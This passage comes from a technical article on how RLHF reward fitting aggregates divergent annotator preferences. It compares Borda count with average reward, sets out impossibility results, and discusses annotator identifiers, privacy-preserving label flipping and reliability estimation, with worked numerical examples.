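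Suppose 80% of customers are well off and the information is worth −1 to them, while it is worth +10 to the other 20%. The average reward for including it is then $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times10=1.2$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of choices in favour of including it is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-1)+0.2\,\sigma(10)\approx 41.5\%,$$

which gives a fitted reward gap of −0.34. If the grant were worth 1,000 to low-income students instead of 10, the average reward would rise to 199, but the share would stay at 41.5%, because those students were already choosing the information almost every time.

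If the inconvenience to well-off students were only 0.5, they would choose less consistently, and the share would rise to 50.2%, just enough for the information to win. The randomness in people's choices therefore gives some evidence of how much they care, but not once a preference is strong enough to decide nearly every choice.

Average reward doesn't always protect the minority. If low-income customers gain 10 from the information and the others lose 1, average reward favors leaving it out once fewer than one customer in eleven has a low income. A company whose customers are richer than the students it wants to serve would have to correct for that difference under either rule. It could also reveal the hidden context, for example by having the chatbot ask about family income.

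### Compromises that few people want

Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of people.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because people who like long summaries prefer medium to short, and people who like short ones prefer medium to long.

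Medium's lead is extremely small, with 50.3% of the choices against either rival and a fitted gap of 0.013. It would take about 100,000 labels on a pair for that lead to reach twice its standard error. Here the fit mainly loses how strongly people feel, since it gives all three lengths almost the same reward. The lead would grow if everyone chose more consistently, with medium's share rising to 59% if everyone's rewards were doubled and to 67% if people always picked the option they preferred. The data also satisfy the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because the example treats short and long alike, so a developer who checked the log odds around the loop would find nothing wrong.

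The effect on a language model depends on how strongly the developer optimises the reward. Best-of-N sampling would pick a medium summary whenever one was available, however small the reward gap. In RLHF with a weight of 0.1 on the penalty for moving away from the original model, a gap of 0.013 would raise the odds of a medium summary over a short one by only about 14%. Halpern and colleagues warn that stronger optimisation can turn small errors in the reward into large changes in behaviour.

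Dumoulin and colleagues found the same kind of compromise in a simulation. One annotator liked iced coffee, with an ideal temperature of −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10, and the other liked hot coffee, with an ideal of 2.5. For each pair of coffees, the program had the iced-coffee drinker choose 40% of the time and the hot-coffee drinker 60%, without recording who chose. The model trained on these choices favored lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. In their earlier simulation, the network had recovered the preferences of a single annotator who had both tastes.

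The hot-coffee drinker in the simulation was less fussy than the iced-coffee drinker. Serving coffee slightly cooler than the hot-coffee drinker's ideal hardly changes that drinker's choices, but the cooler coffee wins more of the iced-coffee drinker's comparisons. The Borda count therefore peaks between the two ideals.

The researchers repeated the test with a language model and 32,768 pairs of sentences. Half the choices came from a simulated annotator trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and half from one trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The adapted model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When the choices came instead from a single annotator who liked both lengths, the adapted model learned to write both short and long sentences. All these annotators were programs with sharply opposed tastes, so the experiments show that the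 mechanism works in a neural network but don't measure how often real annotators are this divided.

### Changing the comparisons changes the winner

An option's Borda count depends on which other options the developer compared it with, and how often. In the example of the experts and beginners, if the in-between explanation makes up only 2% of the options drawn and the other two share the rest equally, the simple explanation has the highest Borda count. If the in-between explanation's share rises to 4%, the technical explanation has the highest count instead.

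Neither group's preferences have changed. The technical and simple explanations almost tie when compared directly, so their results against the in-between explanation decide the order. The technical one does better there, at 57.5% to the simple one's 52.0%, because beginners only mildly prefer the in-between explanation to the technical one, while experts strongly prefer it to the simple one. The order switches at a share of about 3.7%. The leads are at most 0.1 percentage points at shares of 2% and 4%, but the technical explanation leads by 1.7 points when the shares are equal. More labels don't help, since these are the results with unlimited data.

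The fitted ranking also depends on how consistently people choose. When annotators share one reward, halving everyone's reliability only rescales the fit. In this example, with equal shares, the same change moves the simple explanation back into first place, even though each group still ranks the three explanations as before.

Language models make this dependence hard to control because they often write the same answer in several ways. Adding one paraphrase of the in-between explanation, drawn as often as the original, would raise that explanation's total share from 2% to about 3.9%, enough to change the winner. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer can merge exact copies, but that responses differing only in wording are harder to merge. The number of paraphrases depends on how the developer sampled the responses, so switching to a different language model to write them can change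 the reward even if the annotators stay the same.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They grouped respondents by political leaning and inferred each group's reward for an answer from the share of the group that chose it. They then calculated Borda counts with all answers drawn equally often and searched for the smallest change in sampling that would alter the ranking. They found such a change for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 questions it could change the top answer. For half of the 306, it was enough to move less than 23% of the draws from some answers to others (a total variation distance below 0.23).

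They call such a change modest, but if a question has four answers at 25% each, moving 23% of the draws can almost eliminate one of them. The search also looked for the most damaging shift, and a shift that arises by chance in ordinary sampling may not resemble it. For the other 80% of questions, no mix of the answers would change the ranking. But political leaning captures only some of the differences between people, and finer groups might have disagreed more.

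One question was how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 changed the Borda winner. "Not at all likely", the top choice of Republicans, had the highest average reward. The researchers picked this question because the two methods disagreed on it. They report that Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking for most questions, perhaps because the groups often answered alike.

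Another of their experiments suggests that the difference is often small. They relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short or medium-length text, and trained an ordinary reward model on the anonymous labels. It ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the average reward. Training on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%, though some of the improvement may have come from those labels being less random.

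### Average reward or Borda count?

The argument for average reward is that it reflects how much people care and doesn't depend on which options the developer compared. Shirali and colleagues add a formal argument. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement among rules that score each option from people's rewards for that option alone. Giving everyone equal weight gives the average.

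A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person fails the test. Suppose one person gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 3, while another gives A 4 and B 2. The lowest reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to both rewards of the person who prefers B would not affect either person's choices, but the lowest reward would become 4 for A and 2 for B, so the rule would pick A.

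The argument accounts for the zero point of each person's rewards but not their scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap measures how consistently someone chooses, so an annotator who reads carefully can look like one who cares more. In the coffee simulation, the iced-coffee drinker's reward falls 16 times as fast with distance from the ideal temperature. If we average the two rewards in the same 40:60 proportions, the best temperature is about −2.1, which is nearly iced, even though the hot-coffee drinker made most of the choices. That could be fair if lukewarm coffee bothers the iced-coffee drinker much more, but the steeper reward could also mean only that this person is better at telling temperatures apart.

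Borda count gives each annotator the same limited influence, however extreme their preferences. If 1% of annotators gave a reward of 1,000 to responses that insult a group they hate, and everyone else gave those responses −5, the average reward would favour the insults. Under Borda count, the 1% would have little effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

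That limit also applies to people with good reasons for a strong preference, such as the students who need the Pell Grant. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly favour a response that the other 10% find deeply offensive. It wins 56% of the choices, even though its average reward is much lower than the alternative's. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count tends to select a compromise that no group strongly objects to, but this works only if the developer included one among the options. With just two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule.

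Shirali and colleagues accept that choosing a rule is a social and political decision, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who chooses average reward cannot, in general, learn it from anonymous comparisons. Ordinary training already produces the Borda count, but this rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences.

### When ordinary training respects majorities

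A developer might have a simpler goal, which is to rank first any option that beats every other option in a majority of choices. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner. The fit can fail to rank it first, as in the example where A beat both B and C by 60% to 40%.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a condition that rules this out. Whenever $a$ beats $b$, $a$ must also do at least as well as $b$ against every other option. A Condorcet winner then does at least as well as any rival in every comparison, so it also has the highest Borda count. Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model always satisfy the condition. The example violates it because A beats B but does worse than B against C.

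*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training follows majority preferences for a different reason, which is that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. If each pair of $n$ responses has exactly one label, a response that beats all the others has $n-1$ wins and no other response can have more than $n-2$, so the fit puts it first. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it. The paper offers this as an explanation of why RLHF works so well in practice.

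However, the "majority" in this theorem is just the one annotator who labelled each pair. If 60% of people prefer A to each of three other responses, and a different random annotator labels each pair, A wins all three comparisons only 22% of the time. The theorem guarantees that the fit follows the labels, but the labels may not reflect what most people want. A neural reward model also learns from similar pairs across many prompts, labelled by different annotators, so its predictions average over people much as they would if several annotators had labelled the same pair. Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental", a result of keeping costs down.

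When each pair has several labels, Halpern and colleagues propose replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks options by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule, so a Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other one) always comes first. The researchers say that many developers already combine labels this way, treating the minority's answers as noise.

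Majority labels would correct some of the rankings above and make others worse. They put A first in the example with the 60% majorities. They also put the simple explanation first however often the in-between one appears, provided there are enough labels to detect a majority of 50.2%. But well-off students still vote down the Pell Grant information, and medium-length summaries do even better, because a majority of 50.3% now counts the same as a unanimous vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes the majority results as constraints when fitting rewards that are weighted sums of features.

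Even when each annotator has a consistent ranking, the majority preferences can form a cycle, as in the earlier case where most preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. No ranking then agrees with all three majorities. If the majorities are the same size and the comparisons are balanced, the fit gives all three options the same reward. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and colleagues that, even with only three annotators, a cycle like this becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A cycle among mediocre responses does little harm, though, if most annotators still prefer some other response to each of them.

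## Deciding what to record about annotators, and what anonymous data cannot show

Average reward depends on how strongly people feel, which can be impossible to tell from anonymous comparisons. For example, two populations might judge the same two responses, with everyone following the Bradley–Terry formula. In the united population, everyone prefers $a$ by 0.4, while in the divided one, 61% prefer $a$ by 4 and 39% prefer $b$ by 8.

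| | United | Divided |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels favouring $a$ | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Average reward gap, $a$ minus $b$ | 0.40 | −0.68 |
| Chance that one person picks $a$ twice | 36% | 59% |

If the dataset doesn't show which labels came from the same person, only the top row is visible. The standard fit returns a gap of 0.4 for both populations, which is right for the united one and favours the wrong response for the divided one. The people who prefer $b$ care twice as much as their opponents, but a preference of 4 would already have made them choose $b$ 98% of the time, so doubling it hardly changes the labels. (The two shares differ slightly in the fourth decimal place, and a gap of 0.402 in the united population would make them equal.)

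This matters only to a developer who wants the average reward. Anonymous labels are enough to find the majority's choice or the Borda count, which the ordinary fit already uses for ranking.

### Three impossibility results

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the simplest version, for people who always choose the option they value more. Suppose option $a$ has a reward of 0 for everyone. In one population, half the people give $b$ a reward of 3 and half give it −1, so its average is 1. In another, half give it 1 and half give it −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between $a$ and $b$, so an algorithm that always computes the same reward from the same data must rank the options the same way for both. For at least one population, that ranking will be wrong about which option has the higher average reward.

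Annotators' average rewards can't be reliably estimated, even if how much people waver is evidence of how much they care. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, with two equally common types of annotator who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, any algorithm's estimate of the average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited labels.

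Their proof also compares two populations. In one, both types prefer $b$ by 0.69 and choose $a$ a third of the time. In the other, one type prefers $b$ by 6.9 and almost never chooses $a$, while the other type prefers $a$ by 0.69 and chooses it two thirds of the time. The overall share choosing $a$ is again one third, but the average gap in favour of $b$ is now 3.1. Strengthening the first type's preference raises this average without limit, and a tiny adjustment to the other type's preference keeps the share at one third. Since $b$ has the higher average in both populations, this proof concerns the size of the gap and not the ranking.

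Shirali and colleagues extended the result for rankings to any continuous relationship between reward gaps and choices. They proved that no algorithm can beat chance at ranking options by average reward using a number of labels that depends only on the average rewards. In one of their three proofs, they take any population, multiply the rewards of a small fraction of it by a large number, and make everyone else indifferent. If the fraction is one in a hundred and the multiplier is 100, the average reward stays the same.

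If everyone originally preferred $a$ by 1, 73% of labels favoured it. After the change, 1% of people prefer it by 100 and the share is 50.5%. Distinguishing that share from an even split at two standard errors takes about 40,000 labels. If one person in 10,000 prefers it by 10,000, the share is 50.005% and about 400 million labels are needed. No number of labels chosen in advance is enough for every population, because a few people might always care more than the developer allowed for.

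These theorems assume that people can assign any reward to any option. The problem is easier under some restrictions, such as allowing only a small number of types. Two types with unknown proportions and $n$ options involve $2n-1$ unknown numbers, while the data contain $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise shares. Two options give three unknowns and one share, but five give nine unknowns and ten shares, so counting unknowns no longer rules out recovering them. Procaccia and colleagues note that earlier work identified such mixtures, given enough options. Language datasets usually have only two responses to each prompt, though, so any extra information has to come from features that responses to different prompts share.

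It also helps to assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose a developer can write a response whose features lie a tenth of the way from those of $b$ to those of $a$. Each person's reward gap between the new response and $b$ is then a tenth of their gap between $a$ and $b$. In the united population 51.0% now prefer the new response to $b$, and in the divided one 48.6% do, so most anonymous labels favor the right option in both. This works because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, where the share is roughly one half plus a quarter of the average gap. But distinguishing 51% from an even split would take around 10,000 labels, and annotators would have to respond to very small differences, which they often overlook.

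Even then, the developer would not know what types of people there are. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this using populations in which half the people have feature weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Every comparison splits evenly however strongly the two halves disagree, so anonymous pairs cannot reveal the types. The average reward is zero in all these populations, so the proof does not rule out finding the average.

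### What linked labels add

Repeat judgements can show whether people waver or firmly disagree, so a developer can use linked labels to tell the united population from the divided one. Suppose 100 people each judge the pair twice. If the developer sets the threshold at 47% picking $a$ both times, about midway between the 36% and 59% in the table, the chance of mistaking one population for the other is only about 1%.

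Annotators' memory could make this test misleading. If everyone in the united population remembered and repeated their first answer, they would choose $a$ both times in 60% of cases, and the population would look divided.

Shirali and colleagues get round the need for exact repeats by training a network on any two comparisons that the same person labelled. The network predicts the chance that the person picks a given response in both. To use it, they enter the same comparison twice. Write $p$ for one person's chance of picking $a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over people. The network then estimates

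$$J_1=\mathbb{E}[p^2],\qquad J_2=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)],$$

where $J_2$ is the chance of picking $a$ and then $b$. Their sum is $\mathbb{E}[p]$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(p)=J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2 .$$

This variance is 0 in the united population and 0.588 − 0.359 = 0.229 in the divided one. If the training data contain no exact repeats, the network has to extrapolate from people's answers to different questions, and the estimate depends on how well it extrapolates.

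The variance allows a correction to the usual loss. Let $m$ be the average reward gap and $V$ the variance of the gap between people. Approximating the logistic function near $m$ gives

$$P(a\succ b)\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V,\qquad V\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\sigma'(m)^2}.$$

Ordinary training uses only $\sigma(m)$. The logistic curve flattens, so strong preferences affect the share of choices less than they affect the average reward. The extra term accounts for this. Shirali and colleagues use the corrected probability in the DPO loss and scale the extra term by a multiplier.

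In the example, the corrected formula gives a gap of 0.4 for the united population. For the divided population, the gap that matches the observed 59.9% is about −1.3. The true average is −0.68, so the correction identifies the right response but overstates the gap.

The correction can also fail. If the 39% prefer $b$ by 5 instead of 8, the average gap becomes 0.49 in favour of $a$, but the labels barely change, because people who prefer $b$ by 5 already choose it 99.3% of the time. The correction still gives about −1.3, which now favours the wrong response. Two labels from each person can show that a population has two groups with strong, opposite preferences, but they give little evidence about which group's preference is stronger. That evidence has to come from comparisons on which the same people are less certain.

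Shirali and colleagues tested the linked-label correction in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of annotator preferred different places on the circle. The average reward was highest near the favourites of the two outer types, but ordinary DPO produced a policy that favoured the compromise between them. With the correction at the strength their theory recommends, the policy favoured the two outer places, and stronger corrections brought it even closer to the best policy. They did not test the correction on a language model.

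### Separating disagreement from having no preference

An even split might also mean that nobody has a preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe each comparison with three numbers. The direction $\mu$ is the share choosing $a$ minus the share choosing $b$. The lasting disagreement $\tau$ is how much the average answer varies from person to person, with $a$ counted as 1, $b$ as −1 and no preference as 0. The third number, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it. They assume that people with no preference, if forced to choose, pick either option with equal probability.

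Anonymous forced choices determine only $\mu$. The other two can take any values that satisfy

$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

When 60% of labels favour $a$, $\mu$ is 0.2, so up to 80% of the answers could be coin tosses. For example, $a$ gets 60% if a fifth of people always choose it and the rest guess. Repeat judgements by the same people identify $\tau$, which is four times the variance of $p$ above. They don't identify $\alpha$, because somebody who weighs up two close responses and wavers gives the same repeat answers as somebody who guesses. A "no preference" button identifies $\alpha$ but not $\tau$, so a developer who wants to know both needs repeat judgements and the button.

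Saravanan and colleagues suggest that developers ask for more information or leave the question open if many people have no preference, and consider personalising the system if disagreement lasts. Otherwise, averaging the labels is reasonable. In simulations with 512 ordinary labels per comparison and up to 64 of each richer kind of label, only the combination of repeats and a "no preference" option reliably identified the right action. Real annotators may be harder to classify, since they disagree about when to call a tie.

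Estimating these numbers separately for every comparison would also require many labels. The paper's worst-case bound calls for about 3,500 repeated judgements and 14,000 single labels on one comparison to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. An ordinary margin-of-error calculation suggests that about 400 repeats would be enough if single labels were plentiful. Even 400 is far more than any language dataset has for a single comparison, so in practice a developer has to pool many comparisons.

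### What lasting pseudonyms make possible

A lasting pseudonym links all of a person's labels instead of two at a time, so researchers can sort annotators into types. When experts and beginners compared explanations of a scientific idea, experts chose the technical explanation over the in-between one 88% of the time and beginners did so 27% of the time. If the two groups are equally common, an annotator who makes one such choice is 77% likely to be an expert, and one who makes three similar choices is 97% likely to be.

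Chidambaram and colleagues built this reasoning into a version of DPO that does not need to know the types in advance. It starts with several copies of a language model, one for each supposed type, and then alternates between two steps. For annotator $i$ and type $k$, the weight is

$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice }j\text{ of annotator }i)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_{\ell}\prod_j P_{\ell}(\text{choice }j\text{ of annotator }i)},$$

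where $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of how common the type is and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to a choice. The next step retrains each model with every annotator's labels weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$, and updates $\eta_k$ to the average weight. The algorithm never sees a group label, but it does need to know which choices came from the same annotator.

The developer has to choose the number of annotator types, and the method assumes that prompts are unrelated to type. This holds if the developer assigns prompts at random, but it is doubtful for HH-RLHF, where the crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and beginners probably ask different questions from experts. Shirali and colleagues add that the procedure is complex and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the types requires further assumptions.

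To get one system for everyone, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the models to minimise the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own model. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its regret, because regret is the difference between two of those rewards. Minimising the largest regret therefore avoids the objection to maximising the lowest reward, but it is still a different goal from maximising the average.

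### Recording groups, and asking every group

A developer could instead record a characteristic such as profession or income, fit a reward for each group, and weight the groups by their share of the intended users. But this solves the problem only if people within each group want similar things. If everyone in the divided population described above belonged to one recorded group, their comparisons would be as ambiguous as before.

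With a label from every group on every comparison, average reward can be learned directly. Suppose the groups are equally large and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The odds that all of them choose $a$, given that they all agree, are the product of the groups' separate odds. Writing $\Delta_u$ for the reward gap in group $u$, we get

$$\log\frac{P(\text{all choose }a)}{P(\text{all choose }b)}=\sum_u \Delta_u .$$

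Dividing by the number of groups gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues turned this into a loss for DPO that uses only the unanimous comparisons.

The method can waste almost all of the labels it collects. Experts prefer the technical explanation by 5, and beginners prefer the simple one by 6. An expert and a beginner agree on this pair only 0.9% of the time, so collecting 100 unanimous results would take about 22,000 labels. The estimate also relies on people choosing against strong preferences exactly as often as the formula predicts. If 1% of all labels were accidentally flipped, most of the unanimous results would come from those flips, and the estimated average gap would shrink from −0.5 to −0.15.

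Shirali and colleagues prove that, with four or more groups following the Bradley–Terry formula, no loss can learn from split votes and still always find the best policy. The theorem covers losses that use a comparison only through the probabilities that the new and original language models give to its two responses. To find the best policy, such a loss must have an expected slope of zero at the correct average gap, for every combination of group preferences with that average. Only losses that ignore split votes meet this condition.

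The theorem doesn't apply to methods that train reward models first. A developer can fit one reward model per group, using every label, and average their scores. The developer can then relabel the comparisons with the average score and run ordinary DPO. This requires training and storing a model for each group.

Shirali and colleagues also tested unanimous labels with DPO in their experiment with three simulated types of people, who preferred different lengths of text. The figures are the share of test pairs that each trained version of Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, ranked in the same order as the average reward.

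| Training labels | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| One random type per pair, anonymous | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| All three types agree | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Both methods improved by 4.3 points. But when the three simulated types disagreed on a pair, the researchers drew new answers from all three until they matched, instead of discarding the pair. Even on a pair where everyone is indifferent, this takes 12 answers on average, compared with one for the anonymous data. Real annotators would notice being asked the same question until they agreed. The experiment therefore shows how much unanimous labels help once a developer has them, but not whether collecting them is a good use of a labelling budget.

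### Looking for disagreement without identifiers

Many existing datasets have no identifiers, so researchers have looked for signs of disagreement in the anonymous labels themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that outputs a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the distribution is a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted chance of choosing $a$ is

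$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response gets a large $s$ if its results against other responses are closer to even than its mean would suggest.

A dataset's $r^2$ is the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explain. On HH-RLHF, it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed that information was missing when the researchers hid which criterion each label followed. Another version of the model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so $r^2$ values are comparable only within one version.

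Scoring each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution penalises responses that are good by one criterion and bad by the other. With this score, one version rated the harmful response higher in 13% of the jailbreak pairs, compared with 25% for the ordinary reward model, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points.

This method does not overcome the impossibility results. Its estimates depend on the assumption that the variation in one response's reward is independent of the variation in another's. With only $a$ and $b$ to compare, it could not distinguish the united population from the divided one. Careless answers also push results towards an even split, so a large $s$ may reflect inattention instead of conflicting values. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend manually inspecting the responses with the widest distributions.

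*The Sign Estimator* argues that the standard fit gives strong preferences too little influence, and proposes another alternative. But without information about annotators, no method can recover the average reward for every population.

### Asking people to choose among three options

Anonymous pairwise comparisons also don't show which preferences the same person holds. Suppose half of a population always ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half always ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would in a population where all six possible rankings were equally common. If annotators instead pick the best of the three, the first population never picks B, while the second picks each response a third of the time.

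Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version for rewards that follow a joint normal distribution across people. Pairwise choices can't determine how the rewards correlate, even with unlimited data. Best-of-three choices determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale. Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They use a theorem from economics to argue that one choice among three from each person is enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and enough variety in the options. Since each person only has to answer once, the developer doesn't need identifiers.

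Adding a third response to each comparison is a small change to the labelling task, although it gives annotators more to read. These results rely on assumptions about how rewards vary. If each person always makes the same choice, even a complete ranking from everyone doesn't show how strong their preferences are. Assuming a normal distribution or a Bradley–Terry curve supplies that information by linking how often people choose a response to how much they want it.

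The amount of data needed could also be a problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the number of choices must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of options. Their method comes close to that rate, but its guarantee also depends on the probability of the rarest ordering of any three options. Halving that probability multiplies the number of choices the guarantee requires by at least 17 million. Far fewer choices may be enough in practice, but strongly lopsided comparisons will provide only weak evidence about correlations.

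### Which public datasets keep identifiers

PRISM, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to find people who contradicted themselves, is among the most useful public datasets for this purpose. It links each participant's ratings to a pseudonym and to survey answers about their background. Participants also scored up to four responses to their opening prompt, so the data contain rankings of more than two options. PluriHarms also shows which ratings came from the same annotator, but it contains no choices between responses.

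OpenAI's 2020 dataset of summary comparisons includes a code for each worker. A 2023 release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations includes anonymised user codes. Its votes came from about 13,000 internet addresses, an average of two or three votes each. That is enough to link some labels to the same user, but too few to work out most users' types. HH-RLHF contains only the chosen and rejected conversations, so it has no annotator identifiers, and neither does Compar:IA.

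A developer who discards the links between comparisons and annotators can't restore them later. Keeping a random code for each annotator takes almost no extra work during collection, so the main argument against it is privacy.

### Protecting annotators' privacy

A pseudonym hides an annotator's name but leaves their pattern of answers visible. Somebody who knows a few of the annotator's opinions might recognise their other answers, especially if the annotator also wrote the prompts or is recorded as belonging to a small group. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing only some of its information about which labels came from the same person. The variance correction needs only pairs of labels from the same annotator, so a public dataset could give each pair its own random code without revealing that several pairs came from one person.

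Another option is to flip some labels on purpose. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a similar method for surveys with embarrassing questions. Before storing a label, the software reverses it with a known probability $e$. The developer can then run the flip equation backwards, from the stored share $\tilde p$ favouring $a$ to the true share $p$:

$$p=\frac{\tilde p-e}{1-2e}.$$

The developer knows the rate $e$ of deliberate flips, unlike that of accidental ones, and so can remove the distortion exactly, but needs about four times as many labels for close comparisons when $e=0.25$. In return, seeing one stored label can change the odds about what the person really chose by a factor of at most $(1-e)/e=3$. Researchers call this kind of guarantee local differential privacy.

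The protection weakens when labels are linked. At $e=0.25$, someone who gives the same answer to 20 similar questions will have about 15 of them stored correctly, which makes the person's view easy to guess. Independent flips also make linked labels less informative, because they multiply the variance of $p$ by $(1-2e)^2$. At the same $e$, the chance that both stored answers are $a$ falls from 36% to 30% in the united population and from 59% to 36% in the divided one. Measuring the variance as precisely as without flips would take roughly 16 times as many linked pairs. A developer who needs to know how much people disagree may therefore do better to keep accurate linked labels under restricted access and publish only the randomised, unlinked ones.

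## Correcting for unreliable annotators and wrong labels

If each annotator has a pseudonym, a developer can estimate everyone's reliability while fitting the reward, by comparing annotators with one another. Someone who often contradicts choices that nearly everyone else makes gets a low reliability estimate, and their labels count for less. The developer doesn't need to know any right answers in advance, but has to assume that most annotators are broadly right.

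### Two formulas for an unreliable annotator

In 2013 Chen and colleagues proposed Crowd-BT, which gives annotator $s$ a probability $q_s$ of reporting the answer that the Bradley–Terry model would have produced. Otherwise the annotator reports the opposite:

$$P_s(a\succ b)=q_s\,\sigma(r_a-r_b)+(1-q_s)\,\sigma(r_b-r_a).$$

This is the flip equation with a personal flip rate of $1-q_s$. The alternative multiplies the reward gap by the annotator's reliability:

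$$P_s(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_a-r_b)\big).$$

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use the second formula and let $\beta_s$ range from −1 to 1.

The formulas agree about ordinary annotators ($q=1$ or $\beta=1$), random clickers ($q=0.5$ or $\beta=0$) and people who always report the reverse ($q=0$ or $\beta=-1$). They disagree about everyone in between. An annotator with $q=0.9$ and one with $\beta=0.8$ behave alike on close pairs but not on clear ones:

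| Reward gap | Better option chosen, $q=0.9$ | Better option chosen, $\beta=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 99.2% |

Crowd-BT suits annotators who sometimes click without looking, while the multiplier $\beta_s$ suits those who read everything but find small differences hard to see. If a careful annotator misclicks on a pair with a reward gap of 6, the loss for that label is 2.3 under Crowd-BT and 4.8 under the multiplier, so a few slips on obvious pairs can greatly lower $\beta_s$.

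### Fitting rewards and reliabilities together

With the reliabilities fixed, finding the best rewards is an ordinary Bradley–Terry problem. With the rewards fixed, finding each reliability is also easy. Searching for both at once is harder, because the likelihood can have several peaks. BoRaEM, the algorithm that Shejole and colleagues propose, alternates between the two easy problems:

1. Set every reward to 0 and every reliability to 0.8.
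2. For each comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the current reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Compute $\eta_i=\beta_{s_i}d_i$ and the weight $\kappa_i=\tanh(\eta_i/2)/(2\eta_i)$, which is 1/4 when $\eta_i=0$.
3. Hold the reliabilities and weights fixed, and choose the rewards that minimise $\sum_i\kappa_i\left(\beta_{s_i}d_i-\frac{1}{2\kappa_i}\right)^2$. This takes one linear equation per option.
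4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each annotator's reliability:

$$\beta_s=\frac{\tfrac12\sum_{i\in I_s}d_i}{\sum_{i\in I_s}\kappa_i d_i^2+1},$$

where $I_s$ is the set of comparisons that annotator $s$ judged.

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, rescale the rewards to a standard size, adjust the reliabilities to match, and return to step 2. Stop when the average log-likelihood barely improves.

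The weights in step 2 replace the logarithm of the logistic function, which has no simple maximum, with a parabola. The parabola touches the curve at the current estimate and lies below it elsewhere, so any step that raises the parabola also raises the likelihood. The 1 in the denominator of step 4 comes from a prior that pulls an annotator's reliability towards zero when they have given few labels. The first round has to update the rewards before the reliabilities, because with every reward at 0 the reliability update would set every reliability to 0. Shejole and colleagues list the two updates in the opposite order.

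Suppose A, B and C currently have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An annotator with a reliability of 0.8 has chosen A over C, A over B, and C over B. The gaps $d_i$ are 2, 1 and −1, which add up to 2. The weights are 0.2075, 0.2375 and 0.2375, so

$$\sum\kappa_i d_i^2=0.830+0.2375+0.2375=1.305,\qquad \beta_s=\frac{1}{1.305+1}\approx0.43.$$

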